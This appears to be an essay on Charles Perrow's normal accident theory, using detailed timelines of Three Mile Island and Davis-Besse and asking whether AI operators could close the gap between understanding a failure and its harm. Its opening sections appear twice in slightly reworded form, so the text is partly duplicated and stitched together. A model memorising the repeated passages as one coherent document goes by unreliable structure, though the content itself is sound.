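# Could AI operators overcome the limits of understanding behind normal accidents?

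## What is a normal accident, and what part does operators' understanding play?

A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not expect. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. His 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* covered only that case, and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other hazardous systems. Perrow argued that some systems will have such accidents from time to time, however well people run them, because of the way their parts connect. He called the accidents "normal" for this reason, not because they are frequent.

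On this account, operators can seldom stop a normal accident because they do not understand it until the damage is under way. An AI operator is an AI system that monitors and diagnoses a running system and may also act on it. It might help because it could watch every instrument at once. How much it would help depends on what the people at Three Mile Island failed to work out and how long they had.

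### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Every part of a large system fails occasionally, and Perrow counts procedures, operators and the surrounding environment as parts. Designers add backups and alarms so that one failure does little harm. An accident can start when two or more small failures combine in a way that bypasses those defences. Two properties of the system determine how likely this is and how far the failures spread.

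A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand immediately. Perrow's everyday example, retold in Psych Safety's summary *Normal Accidents*, is a bad morning in which normally unrelated things, such as coffee and a loaned key, combine to cause trouble. A ruined pot of coffee makes someone late for an appointment, and in the rush they lock their keys inside. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike.

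In the industrial examples too, failures spread between parts that were connected only because they were close together. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi, which happened to tear a gash where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a path from the cargo to the engines. The crew had felt only a slight jar, and they spread the fire by spraying water on the burning oil. *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, by Collins, quotes an account of an airliner fire that began where a bundle of chafed wires lay close to a coffee maker. A short circuit burned through the bundle, but no warning light came on and no circuit breaker opened.

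Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which follow the expected sequence of work or are at least easy to see. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the crane driver did not plan the result but knows exactly what it will be. Systems differ in their degree of complexity, but most interactions are linear even in the most complex systems.

A system is tightly coupled when it has little slack and little room for delay or substitution, so a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others. Perrow's book takes the term from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The bad morning was tightly coupled because the appointment had a fixed hour. If the whole day had been free, each mishap would only have caused a delay. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, could boil dry in two or three minutes. According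 to Perrow, that took 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teaching review of the book, counts a system as loosely coupled if events unfold slowly "on the scale of human thinking times".

The two properties vary independently. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* arranges familiar systems by both, and some of its placements are these:

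| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A university often faces unexpected problems, but it can recover from them, for example by finding a substitute for an absent teacher or reversing a bad decision the next term. A dam failure allows no such recovery, though its cause is usually clear. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another can fail in unexpected ways and also leave little chance to recover, because a fault can spread quickly through the heat connection as well as down the production line.

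Most accidents are component failure accidents, in which a part, a procedure or a person fails and the consequences follow a path that the designers knew about. Perrow puts dam collapses and most mining deaths in this class. He also includes the Bhopal gas leak, the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and argues that people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. The great majority of accidents would therefore still happen even if every normal accident were prevented.

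People can argue about which of the two classes any particular accident belongs to. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, described the accident as an ordinary equipment failure. The company said that one valve had stuck, the plant had the means to deal with it, and the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow bases his answer on the details of the first few hours.

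### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor had two separate water circuits. In the primary circuit, high-pressure water carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where it boiled the water in the secondary circuit. That steam drove a turbine. The pressurizer, a tank attached to the primary circuit, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above the water inside it. A relief valve on top of the tank let steam out if the pressure rose too high, and operators could shut a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve stuck open. No instrument measured the depth of water over the core, so the operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer.

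Most of the timings come from two investigations. One is *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the account by the President's Commission. The other is *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, by Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Malone's team built a full-size mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through what they had done.

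At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air line that worked some valves. The turbine shut down two seconds later. With less heat leaving it, the primary water warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction, though the decay of radioactive material kept producing about 6 percent as much heat as before. So far, the crew correctly believed they were dealing with a routine shutdown.

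Three emergency pumps came on to replace the lost feedwater. At 14 seconds an operator saw them running and assumed that water was reaching the steam generators, but a closed valve on each line was blocking it. These valves were supposed to stay open except during one test, so the operators had little reason to suspect them. Two lamps showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hung over one, and nobody has explained why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry at about a minute and 45 seconds. An operator found the closed valves at eight minutes and opened them. The President's Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the confusion.

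The failure that mattered came at 13 seconds. Pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, and the control system cut the power that held it open, but the valve stuck open. A red lamp on the panel went out. Because the lamp was wired to the command rather than the valve, it could show a person or a machine only that the command to open had ended. The crew took the dark lamp to mean the valve was closed, as they had been trained to do. The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was another clue, since one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe often read close to 200°F on an ordinary day. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's proper opening.

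Water was now escaping from the primary circuit, and at two minutes the falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling system, which began to pump in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The crew had seen this happen after earlier turbine shutdowns, when the pressure dipped for harmless reasons. They were worried about the pressurizer, where the water level was rising fast. Their instructors had warned them never to let it fill completely, a state known as "going solid", because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure and might damage the system. According to their written procedure, both pressure and level would fall in a leak. Here the level was rising while the pressure fell, so it did not look like a leak. At 4 minutes 38 seconds they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

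Within another minute the primary water was hot enough to boil at its reduced pressure. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water into the pressurizer. From then on the core could lose water while the gauge went up. The crew thought the system had too much water and began to drain some.

Over the next hour, evidence of a leak accumulated amid many other signals. A hundred alarms had sounded within minutes. The computer that printed the plant's data fell as much as an hour and a half behind. A separate fault in the secondary circuit occupied Zewe and one of the two control room operators for most of the first hour. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the sump of the reactor building. The water came from the stuck valve through an overflowing drain tank, but the gauges for that tank were on a panel outside the main working area and did not record trends. The crew instead suspected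 a burst tube in one steam generator, because its water level had kept rising after they closed its valves. When they isolated the generator, the pressure in the building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their mistaken theory.

Shortly after 5:00 the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The vibration readings exceeded the limits that the operating rules set to protect the pumps, so the crew shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, knowing that this would end the forced flow through the core.

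By about 6:00 the top of the core was uncovered and some fuel rods had burst. Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, 142 minutes after the relief valve had opened (138 minutes according to Malone and colleagues). Who thought of closing it remains uncertain. A Babcock & Wilcox representative had asked about the valve on a conference call soon after 6:00. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try. Pressure began to recover at once, but nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. According to *Accidents, Normal*, more than half of the core melted.

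### Acting on a familiar picture

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that the interactions in complex industrial systems are generally "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". This is because people often cannot see the interactions, as nobody could see the steam forming in the core, and may not believe the signs when they are visible. The 1981 article adds that in the meantime operators assume something they understand is happening, and act on that. This closely fits one supervisor's testimony that the crew knew they were facing something unusual, but "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about."

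According to Ohio University's review, an operator makes a tentative guess, sees the next few readings agree with it, and forgets that it was a guess. Later readings that contradict it then seem mysterious or look like instrument faults. That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the reactor building, and the control room recorded a spike in pressure. An operator testified that they had more or less dismissed it as an instrument malfunction. Perrow points out that this was not foolish, since several instruments were malfunctioning.

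The investigators disagreed about how far the crew were to blame. The President's Commission held that falling pressure together with a steady water temperature "should have clearly alerted the operators" to a leak. Malone and colleagues concluded that the equipment, displays, procedures and training caused the errors, not any deficiency in the operators. I am inclined to agree with Malone and colleagues, at least about the first few minutes, when the written symptoms of a leak did not match what the panel showed.

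## What is a normal accident, and what part does operators' understanding play?

A normal accident, or system accident, is an accident in which several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not expect. The American sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. His 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* covered that accident, and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other hazardous systems. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he argued that some systems will have them from time to time however well people run them, because of the way their parts connect. The word does not mean that the accidents are frequent.

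On this account, operators can seldom stop a normal accident, because they do not understand it until the damage is under way. An AI operator, meaning an AI system that monitors and diagnoses a running system and may also act on it, might help because it could watch every instrument at once. How much it would help depends on what the people at Three Mile Island failed to work out and how long they had.

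### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Every part of a large system fails now and then, and Perrow counts procedures, operators and the environment among the parts. Designers add backups and alarms so that one failure does little harm. Trouble starts when two or more small failures combine in a way that bypasses those defences. Two properties of the system determine how likely that is and how far the damage spreads.

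A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand immediately. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells Perrow's everyday example of a bad morning, in which normally unrelated problems combine. A ruined pot of coffee makes someone late for an appointment, and in the rush they lock their keys inside. They have lent out the spare key, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and the bus drivers are on strike.

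The industrial examples work the same way. A tanker on the Mississippi, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, grazed a sunken wreck, which happened to gash it where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a path from the cargo to the engines. The crew had felt only a slight jar, and they spread the burning oil by turning water hoses on it. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes an account of an airliner fire that also began with two things that were merely close together, a bundle of chafed wires and a coffee maker. A short circuit burned the insulation off several wires, but no warning light came on and no circuit breaker opened.

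Perrow contrasts these with linear interactions, which follow the expected sequence of work or are at least plain to see. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the crane driver knows exactly what will happen, even though the driver didn't plan it. Systems differ in degree, and even in the most complex ones, most interactions are linear.

A system is tightly coupled when it has little slack, delay or room for substitution, so that a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others. Perrow's book takes the term from mechanics, where it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The bad morning was tightly coupled because the appointment had a fixed hour. If the whole day had been free, each mishap would only have caused a delay. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor, could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow puts the comparable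 time for other manufacturers' designs at 15 or 30 minutes. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a teaching review of the book, says coupling is not tight if events unfold slowly "on the scale of human thinking times".

The two properties vary independently. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* arranges familiar systems by both, and some of its placements are these:

| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
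|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A university often has unexpected problems, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. When a dam fails, the cause is usually clear, but there is no such chance to recover. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another can fail in ways that are both unexpected and hard to recover from, because a fault can spread through the heat connection as well as down the production line.

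Most accidents are component failure accidents rather than normal accidents. A part, a procedure or a person fails, and the consequences follow a path that the designers knew about. Perrow puts dam collapses and most mining and manufacturing accidents in this class, along with the Bhopal gas leak, the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. According to *Accidents, Normal*, people made large, avoidable mistakes in each of these four disasters. Preventing every normal accident would therefore still leave the great majority of accidents.

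People can disagree about which class an accident belongs to. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, described the accident as an ordinary equipment failure. The company said that one valve had stuck, the plant was equipped to handle it, and the operators had not followed procedure. Perrow bases his answer on the details of the first few hours.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

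The reactor had two water circuits. In the primary circuit, water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank on the primary circuit, the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam above it and kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top let steam out if the pressure rose too high, and operators could shut a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve stuck open. No instrument measured the depth of water over the core, so the operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer.

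Most of the timings come from the President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* and from *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), which Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Malone and colleagues built a full-size mock-up of the control room from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions during the accident.

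At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air line that worked some valves. The turbine shut down two seconds later. With less heat leaving it, the primary water warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened as it should. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction, but radioactive decay kept producing about 6 percent as much heat as before. So far the crew believed this was a routine shutdown, and the main system was behaving like one.

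Three emergency pumps started up to replace the lost feedwater. At 14 seconds an operator saw that they were running and assumed that water was reaching the steam generators, but a closed valve blocked each line. The plant's rules required these valves to be open except during one test, so there was little reason to suspect them. Two lamps showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hung over one, and nobody has explained why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry at about a minute and 45 seconds. An operator found the closed valves at eight minutes and opened them. The President's Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the confusion.

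The failure that mattered came at 13 seconds, when the relief valve stuck open. Pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, and the control system had cut the power that held it open. A red lamp on the panel went out, but it was wired to follow the command, not the valve, so it could show a person or a machine only that the command to open had ended. The crew took the dark lamp to mean that the valve was closed, as their training had taught them to. The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was another clue, since one procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe often read close to 200°F on an ordinary day. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F that morning and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's proper opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

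Water was now escaping from the primary circuit, and at two minutes the falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling system, which began pumping in about 1,000 gallons a minute. This did not alarm the crew, because an ordinary turbine shutdown had sometimes taken the pressure just as low. They were worried about the pressurizer, where the water level was climbing fast. Their instructors had warned them never to let it fill completely, which operators call "going solid", because without the steam cushion they would struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system. Their written procedure for a leak told them to expect both pressure and level to fall, but the level was rising. At 4 minutes 38 seconds they cut back the emergency cooling, shutting off one pump and reducing the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

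Within another minute, the primary water was hot enough to boil at its reduced pressure. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water out of it into the pressurizer. From then on, the pressurizer's water-level gauge could rise while the core lost water. The crew took the rising level to mean that the system had too much water and began to drain some.

Over the next hour, evidence of a leak accumulated, but the crew had much else to deal with. A hundred alarms had sounded within minutes. The computer that printed the plant's data fell as much as an hour and a half behind. A separate fault in the secondary circuit occupied Zewe and one of the two control room operators for most of the first hour. At 4:11 an alarm reported high water in the sump of the reactor building. The water had come from the stuck valve through a drain tank, but the gauges for that tank were on a panel outside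 the main working area and did not record trends. The crew instead suspected a burst tube in one steam generator, because its level had kept rising after they closed its valves. They isolated the generator, and the pressure in the building fell slightly, which seemed to confirm their mistaken explanation.

Shortly after 5:00, the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The readings exceeded the limits that the operating rules set to protect the pumps. The crew shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow through the core.

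By about 6:00 some fuel rods had burst, and the water was soon below the top of the core. Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, 142 minutes after the relief valve had opened (138 minutes according to Malone and colleagues). It remains uncertain who thought of closing it. A Babcock & Wilcox representative had asked about the valve on a conference call soon after 6:00. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. Pressure began to recover, but nobody turned the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. According to *Accidents, Normal*, more than half of the core melted.

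### Acting on a familiar picture

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that interactions in complex industrial systems are generally "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". He explains that people often cannot see the interactions, as nobody could see the steam forming in the core, and that they may not believe the signs they can see. In his 1981 article, he adds that operators meanwhile assume that something they understand is happening, and act on that assumption. This closely fits one supervisor's testimony that the crew knew they were facing something unusual, but "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about."

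Ohio University's review describes how such a picture becomes fixed. An operator makes a tentative guess, the next few readings agree with it, and the operator forgets that it was a guess. Later readings that contradict it seem mysterious. That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the reactor building, and the control room instruments showed a sharp spike in pressure. An operator testified that the crew had more or less dismissed the spike as an instrument malfunction. Perrow points out that this was not unreasonable, since some instruments were malfunctioning.

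The investigators disagreed about how far the crew were to blame. The President's Commission said that falling pressure together with a steady water temperature "should have clearly alerted the operators" to a leak. Malone and colleagues traced the errors to the equipment, displays, procedures and training, and found no deficiency in the operators. The record supports their view for at least the first few minutes, because the written symptoms of a leak did not match what the panel showed.

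An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson had foreseen the interaction, which poses a harder problem for Perrow. Michelson's memo described a leak, a rising pressurizer level, and operators who cut back the cooling as a result. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and took nine months to reply that it had considered these matters. Perrow responds that such a warning helps only operators who already know which accident they are in. That seems fair, but it makes "incomprehensible" relative to people's circumstances, since an engineer at a desk with no deadline could follow an interaction that a crew with a few minutes and a hundred alarms could not. Scholars still dispute whether the theory is really about this failure of understanding, and *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from MIT, calls Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic" about remedies.

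### The comprehension gap

Let U be the time operators need, counting from the first failure, to understand it well enough to choose an action that works. Let H be the time the failure takes to do serious harm. A comprehension gap exists whenever U is greater than H.

At Three Mile Island, H was about two hours if the first burst fuel rods count as serious harm. U was about two hours and 20 minutes if closing the block valve counts as understanding, so the gap was about 20 minutes. Counting the valve closure as understanding is generous to the crew, given Frederick's remark that they had run out of other ideas. They did not restore the emergency cooling until about 7:20 a.m., and if U is measured to that point, the gap was 80 minutes.

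These figures show that the accident was, in one respect, slower than the phrase "tight coupling" suggests. The crew had to decide about the emergency pumps within five minutes, before they could know that cutting back was wrong. They then had more than an hour and a half to reverse the decision, but the extra time did little to help because they were already sure of their explanation. H was not fixed either, because the crew's own action shortened it.

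An earlier accident shows the benefit of a longer H. On 24 September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling as the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at only about nine percent of its capacity. The operators soon found the faulty valve, and the core was not damaged.

One way to close the gap is to understand the failure faster. A lamp that showed the valve's real position might have made this possible, as might a newcomer with no theory to defend. *Accidents, Normal* credits "a fresh arrival" with saving the rest of the core. Another way is to slow the failure down, with lower power or with steam generators that take half an hour to boil dry. The remaining way is to make understanding unnecessary by finding an action that is safe whatever has gone wrong. The President's Commission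 judged that if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience. Such rules have their own risks. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the pumps on. Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that a revision brought them back close to the old ones.

An AI operator could in principle work on any of these. It might reduce U by checking every reading against many possible explanations, or increase H by isolating a fault early. It might also bring the plant to a safe state before anyone knows the cause. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without further harm, such as a reactor that is shut down and cooled. But an AI operator could also settle on a familiar but wrong explanation, as the crew did, and act on it sooner. Its connections to the plant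 could also spread failures that nobody planned for. The question is whether AI operators can keep U below H in failures that nobody foresaw, once their own effects on U and H are counted.

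## Does the limit lie in operators' minds or in the system's structure?

When Perrow calls an interaction incomprehensible, he leaves open whether the difficulty comes from the people or from the plant. A better operator could remove a difficulty that comes from the people, but would help much less with one that comes from the plant.

On a cognitive reading of the theory, complexity depends on the observer. The tanker on the Mississippi was complex for its crew because they did not know that oil could pass through a shaft seal into the engine room. Someone who knew about the seal and could track the oil would have faced a fairly simple problem. On a structural reading, unplanned paths and a lack of slack are properties of the ship, so the seal would have leaked no matter who was on watch.

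### What Perrow wrote

Perrow's words support both readings. *Normal Accidents* introduces interactive complexity as "a characteristic of a system, not a part or an operator". Its definition of tight coupling also leaves people out. In a tightly coupled plant, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to make the product, and the only spare parts and buffers are those designers put in beforehand. Perrow does allow for a little improvisation, though. The staff at Three Mile Island kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

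But in the same book, Perrow counts some interactions as complex merely because they are "unfamiliar", even though designers intended them. His example is a water supply inside the reactor building that crews seldom use and so forget. Unfamiliarity depends on the person, so such a connection would not be complex for an operator who never forgot it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also explains Perrow's idea in terms of the operator, describing a situation where "no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences" of an action.

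Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, lists eight features of a complex system. Six are properties of the system itself, such as closely spaced parts, feedback loops and controls that affect one another. The other two are indirect information and limited understanding, the second of which concerns people. Perrow admits in the entry that he had developed the cognitive side of the theory less than the structural side. He credits Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear forces, with giving more weight to the limits on human reasoning.

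One passage could support either reading. Perrow quotes an engineer's account of an accident at a chemical plant, where operators could easily misjudge the fuel pressure because the temperature they watched did not always respond to it. The engineer wrote that a system needing "superhuman operators" to stay within safe limits "needs some modification", and Perrow emphasized the first phrase. On the cognitive reading, superhuman operators would solve the problem if they were available, but the engineer had none and wanted to change the plant.

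### What a far more capable operator would change

After understanding a failure, an operator still has to stop it. Let U be the time needed to understand the failure, A the time between choosing an action and its taking effect, and H the time before serious harm. The operator succeeds only if U + A is less than H. If no available action would work, as with a failing dam, A is infinite.

On the cognitive reading, U is usually the reason the sum is too large, and U shrinks as operators become more capable. Far better operators should therefore have far fewer normal accidents in the same plants, even if the same parts break at the same rate. The remaining accidents would mostly be those in which A alone exceeds H.

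On the structural reading, A and H depend mainly on the plant's pipes, valves and reserves, which a better operator does not change. U also has a minimum, because an interaction that nobody planned for must produce a symptom before anyone can diagnose it. Better operators would prevent some accidents, but the rate would level off well above zero.

If operators diagnosed the problem correctly and early in a run of accidents but still could not stop the damage, that would be evidence against the view that the limit lies in their minds. The view that it lies in the system's structure would be weakened if a group of plants changed only their operators and then had far fewer normal accidents. Such a comparison is hard to find. After Three Mile Island, the industry changed its training, equipment and designs together.

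*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on aviation safety, points out that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot cause an accident until some event, such as a valve sticking, sets it off. The structural reading is therefore best stated as a claim about how often accidents happen. In 1981, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of US nuclear power and expected about sixteen more in the next five years, or 400 reactor-years. His article does not define a near accident, so it is hard to say whether he was right.

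### Critics of the theory

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this kind of vagueness his main complaint in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999). He argued that Perrow had never defined complexity and coupling well enough for others to apply them, and that the theory covered very few accidents. In a later article, he argued that poor management could explain even Three Mile Island. Perrow had acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote to his chart of industries, where he wrote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled a system was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart cannot also be evidence that coupling causes accidents.

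Perrow answers criticism of his definitions by citing a study by Wolf and Berniker (1999), which measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the study supports the theory and even extends it. This weakens the charge that complexity and coupling can't be measured. But the study doesn't help decide whether the limit lies in operators' minds or in the system's structure, because a plant with more interactions is usually also harder to understand. Separating the two explanations would require comparing different operators on the same plant.

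On management, Perrow replies that the warnings were lost among thousands of others. US utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and Perrow found that it had no reasonable system for analysing them. Managers at Babcock & Wilcox gave a crucial memo low priority because other work looked more urgent. This part of the problem looks cognitive. An AI system could read 2,000 reports a year and keep them all available, but it would still have to recognise which ones applied to the accident it faced.

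Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but argue that engineers choose them, within limits, for each design, so they are not fixed features of whole industries. Perrow's chart puts space missions among the tightly coupled systems, yet spacecraft designers favour loosely coupled designs. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a control problem that engineers have to solve for the whole system. Engineers can remove a hazard, separate parts or fit interlocks that block dangerous actions, without necessarily adding complexity.

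Leveson and colleagues also locate the problem in the system's structure, but they are less pessimistic than Perrow, and the two sides are closer than they sound. Perrow agrees that air traffic control became less tightly coupled, and he thinks nuclear plants might become highly reliable in time. Leveson and colleagues agree that owners do not always build simple, loosely coupled designs because these are often less efficient. The two sides still disagree, mainly about whether owners will pay for safer designs, and until owners do, operators will have to run the existing plants.

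Leveson and colleagues also show that an accident can happen when every part works as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement produced stray signals, as was normal. The onboard software registered them as a landing and shut off the engines too early, so the craft crashed. The designers had overlooked this interaction between the legs and the software. Slow thinking wasn't the cause, since a machine was in control and responded immediately.

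In *'737-Cabriolet'* (2011), the sociologist John Downer defines an epistemic accident as one that happens when an engineering assumption proves false even though there were good reasons to hold it. His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and release the pressure safely, but many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up instead. Downer places the limit in what engineers know, which fits neither reading well. This limit affects operators of any ability who rely on the same engineering. It is also less permanent than Perrow's, because engineers learn something from each such accident.

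High reliability theorists study organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run hazardous operations for years with few accidents, and they attribute this record to training and attention to small errors. In *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory*, Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) argued that this school and normal accident theory seem to disagree because they look at different moments. High reliability theorists study the long period when people keep errors in check, while normal accident theorists study what happens once errors have combined. Shrivastava and colleagues added that this explanation did not make either theory easier to test.

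A single label for the whole plant also hides changes in coupling over time, since the same plant can have plenty of slack one week and very little the next. For example, a reactor that has just started up for the first time produces much less heat after a shutdown than one that has run at full power.

### Who should be in charge?

Perrow also concluded that the two properties require opposite kinds of control. According to *Accidents, Normal*, tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralised control because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small failures interacting. A plant with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which Perrow thought difficult and perhaps impossible. He saw no clear solution apart from massive redesign.

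The conflict arises because no person can take in the whole plant in all its detail. One AI operator that read every instrument might do so, and it would not have to pass decisions up and down a hierarchy. Leveson and colleagues show why the wider view matters by comparing aircraft carriers with busy airports. On a carrier, the most junior sailor is allowed to abort a landing, because the sky around the ship is usually empty and aborting is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller had the information to prevent this, but an AI system that tracked every aircraft would at least have it.

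But instruments don't record much of what local operators know. Perrow reports testimony that one or two of the thousand or more valves at Three Mile Island could be out of position at any time for no good reason. During the accident, a technician spilled some liquid on his hands, and the staff learned that it was not radioactive when they checked him for exposure. An AI operator would have to get facts like these from people, or from sensors that somebody had thought to install.

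Members of a crew can also disagree with each other. At Three Mile Island, the people who asked about the stuck valve had not been at the panels all night. A plant run by one AI would lack such a second opinion unless its designers provided for one. A single AI operator could still ease Perrow's conflict, but only for the parts of the plant it can observe.

### Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977

Davis-Besse had nearly the same reactor as Three Mile Island, so when its relief valve stuck, its crew had to diagnose much the same problem. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, later wrote *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, reconstructed a timeline from recorders and alarm printouts and sent it to the plant's owner as *Report on Depressurization Event* (1977).

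At 21:34:20 a spurious signal cut off the feedwater to one steam generator, and within a minute the other had lost its feedwater too. As the pressure rose, the relief valve received nine signals to open and close in 40 seconds, and after one of them it stuck open. An operator shut down the reactor at 21:36. The falling pressure started the emergency pumps about a minute later. At 21:40:34, after the water level in the pressurizer had begun to rise, the crew stopped those pumps. By about 21:42 the primary water was boiling, and the pressurizer level soon went off the top of the gauge.

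Up to this point, the crew had made the same mistake that the crew at Three Mile Island would later make. They were also busy. They had spent several minutes restoring water to the seals of the main coolant pumps, and Derivan remembered about 300 of the control room's 800 alarms flashing within five minutes.

Devanney's *A Little Background* reconstructs what Derivan was thinking. About nine minutes in, the pressure stopped falling, although nobody had intervened. A minute later Derivan realised that water was boiling in the core and that the steam was pushing water into the pressurizer, but he still did not know why. At 23 minutes he heard that the pressure in the reactor building was rising, worked out that steam must be leaking into it, and called for the block valve to be shut. Babcock & Wilcox put this at about 21:55. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that reactor pressure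 had fallen from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in those 21 minutes or so.

| | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactor power beforehand** | About 9 percent | Nearly full |
| **Crew cut the emergency cooling** | After 6 minutes | After 5 minutes |
| **Leak stopped** | After about 20 minutes | After 142 minutes |
| **Emergency pumps turned back up** | After 49 minutes | After about 200 minutes |
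| **Core** | Undamaged | More than half melted |

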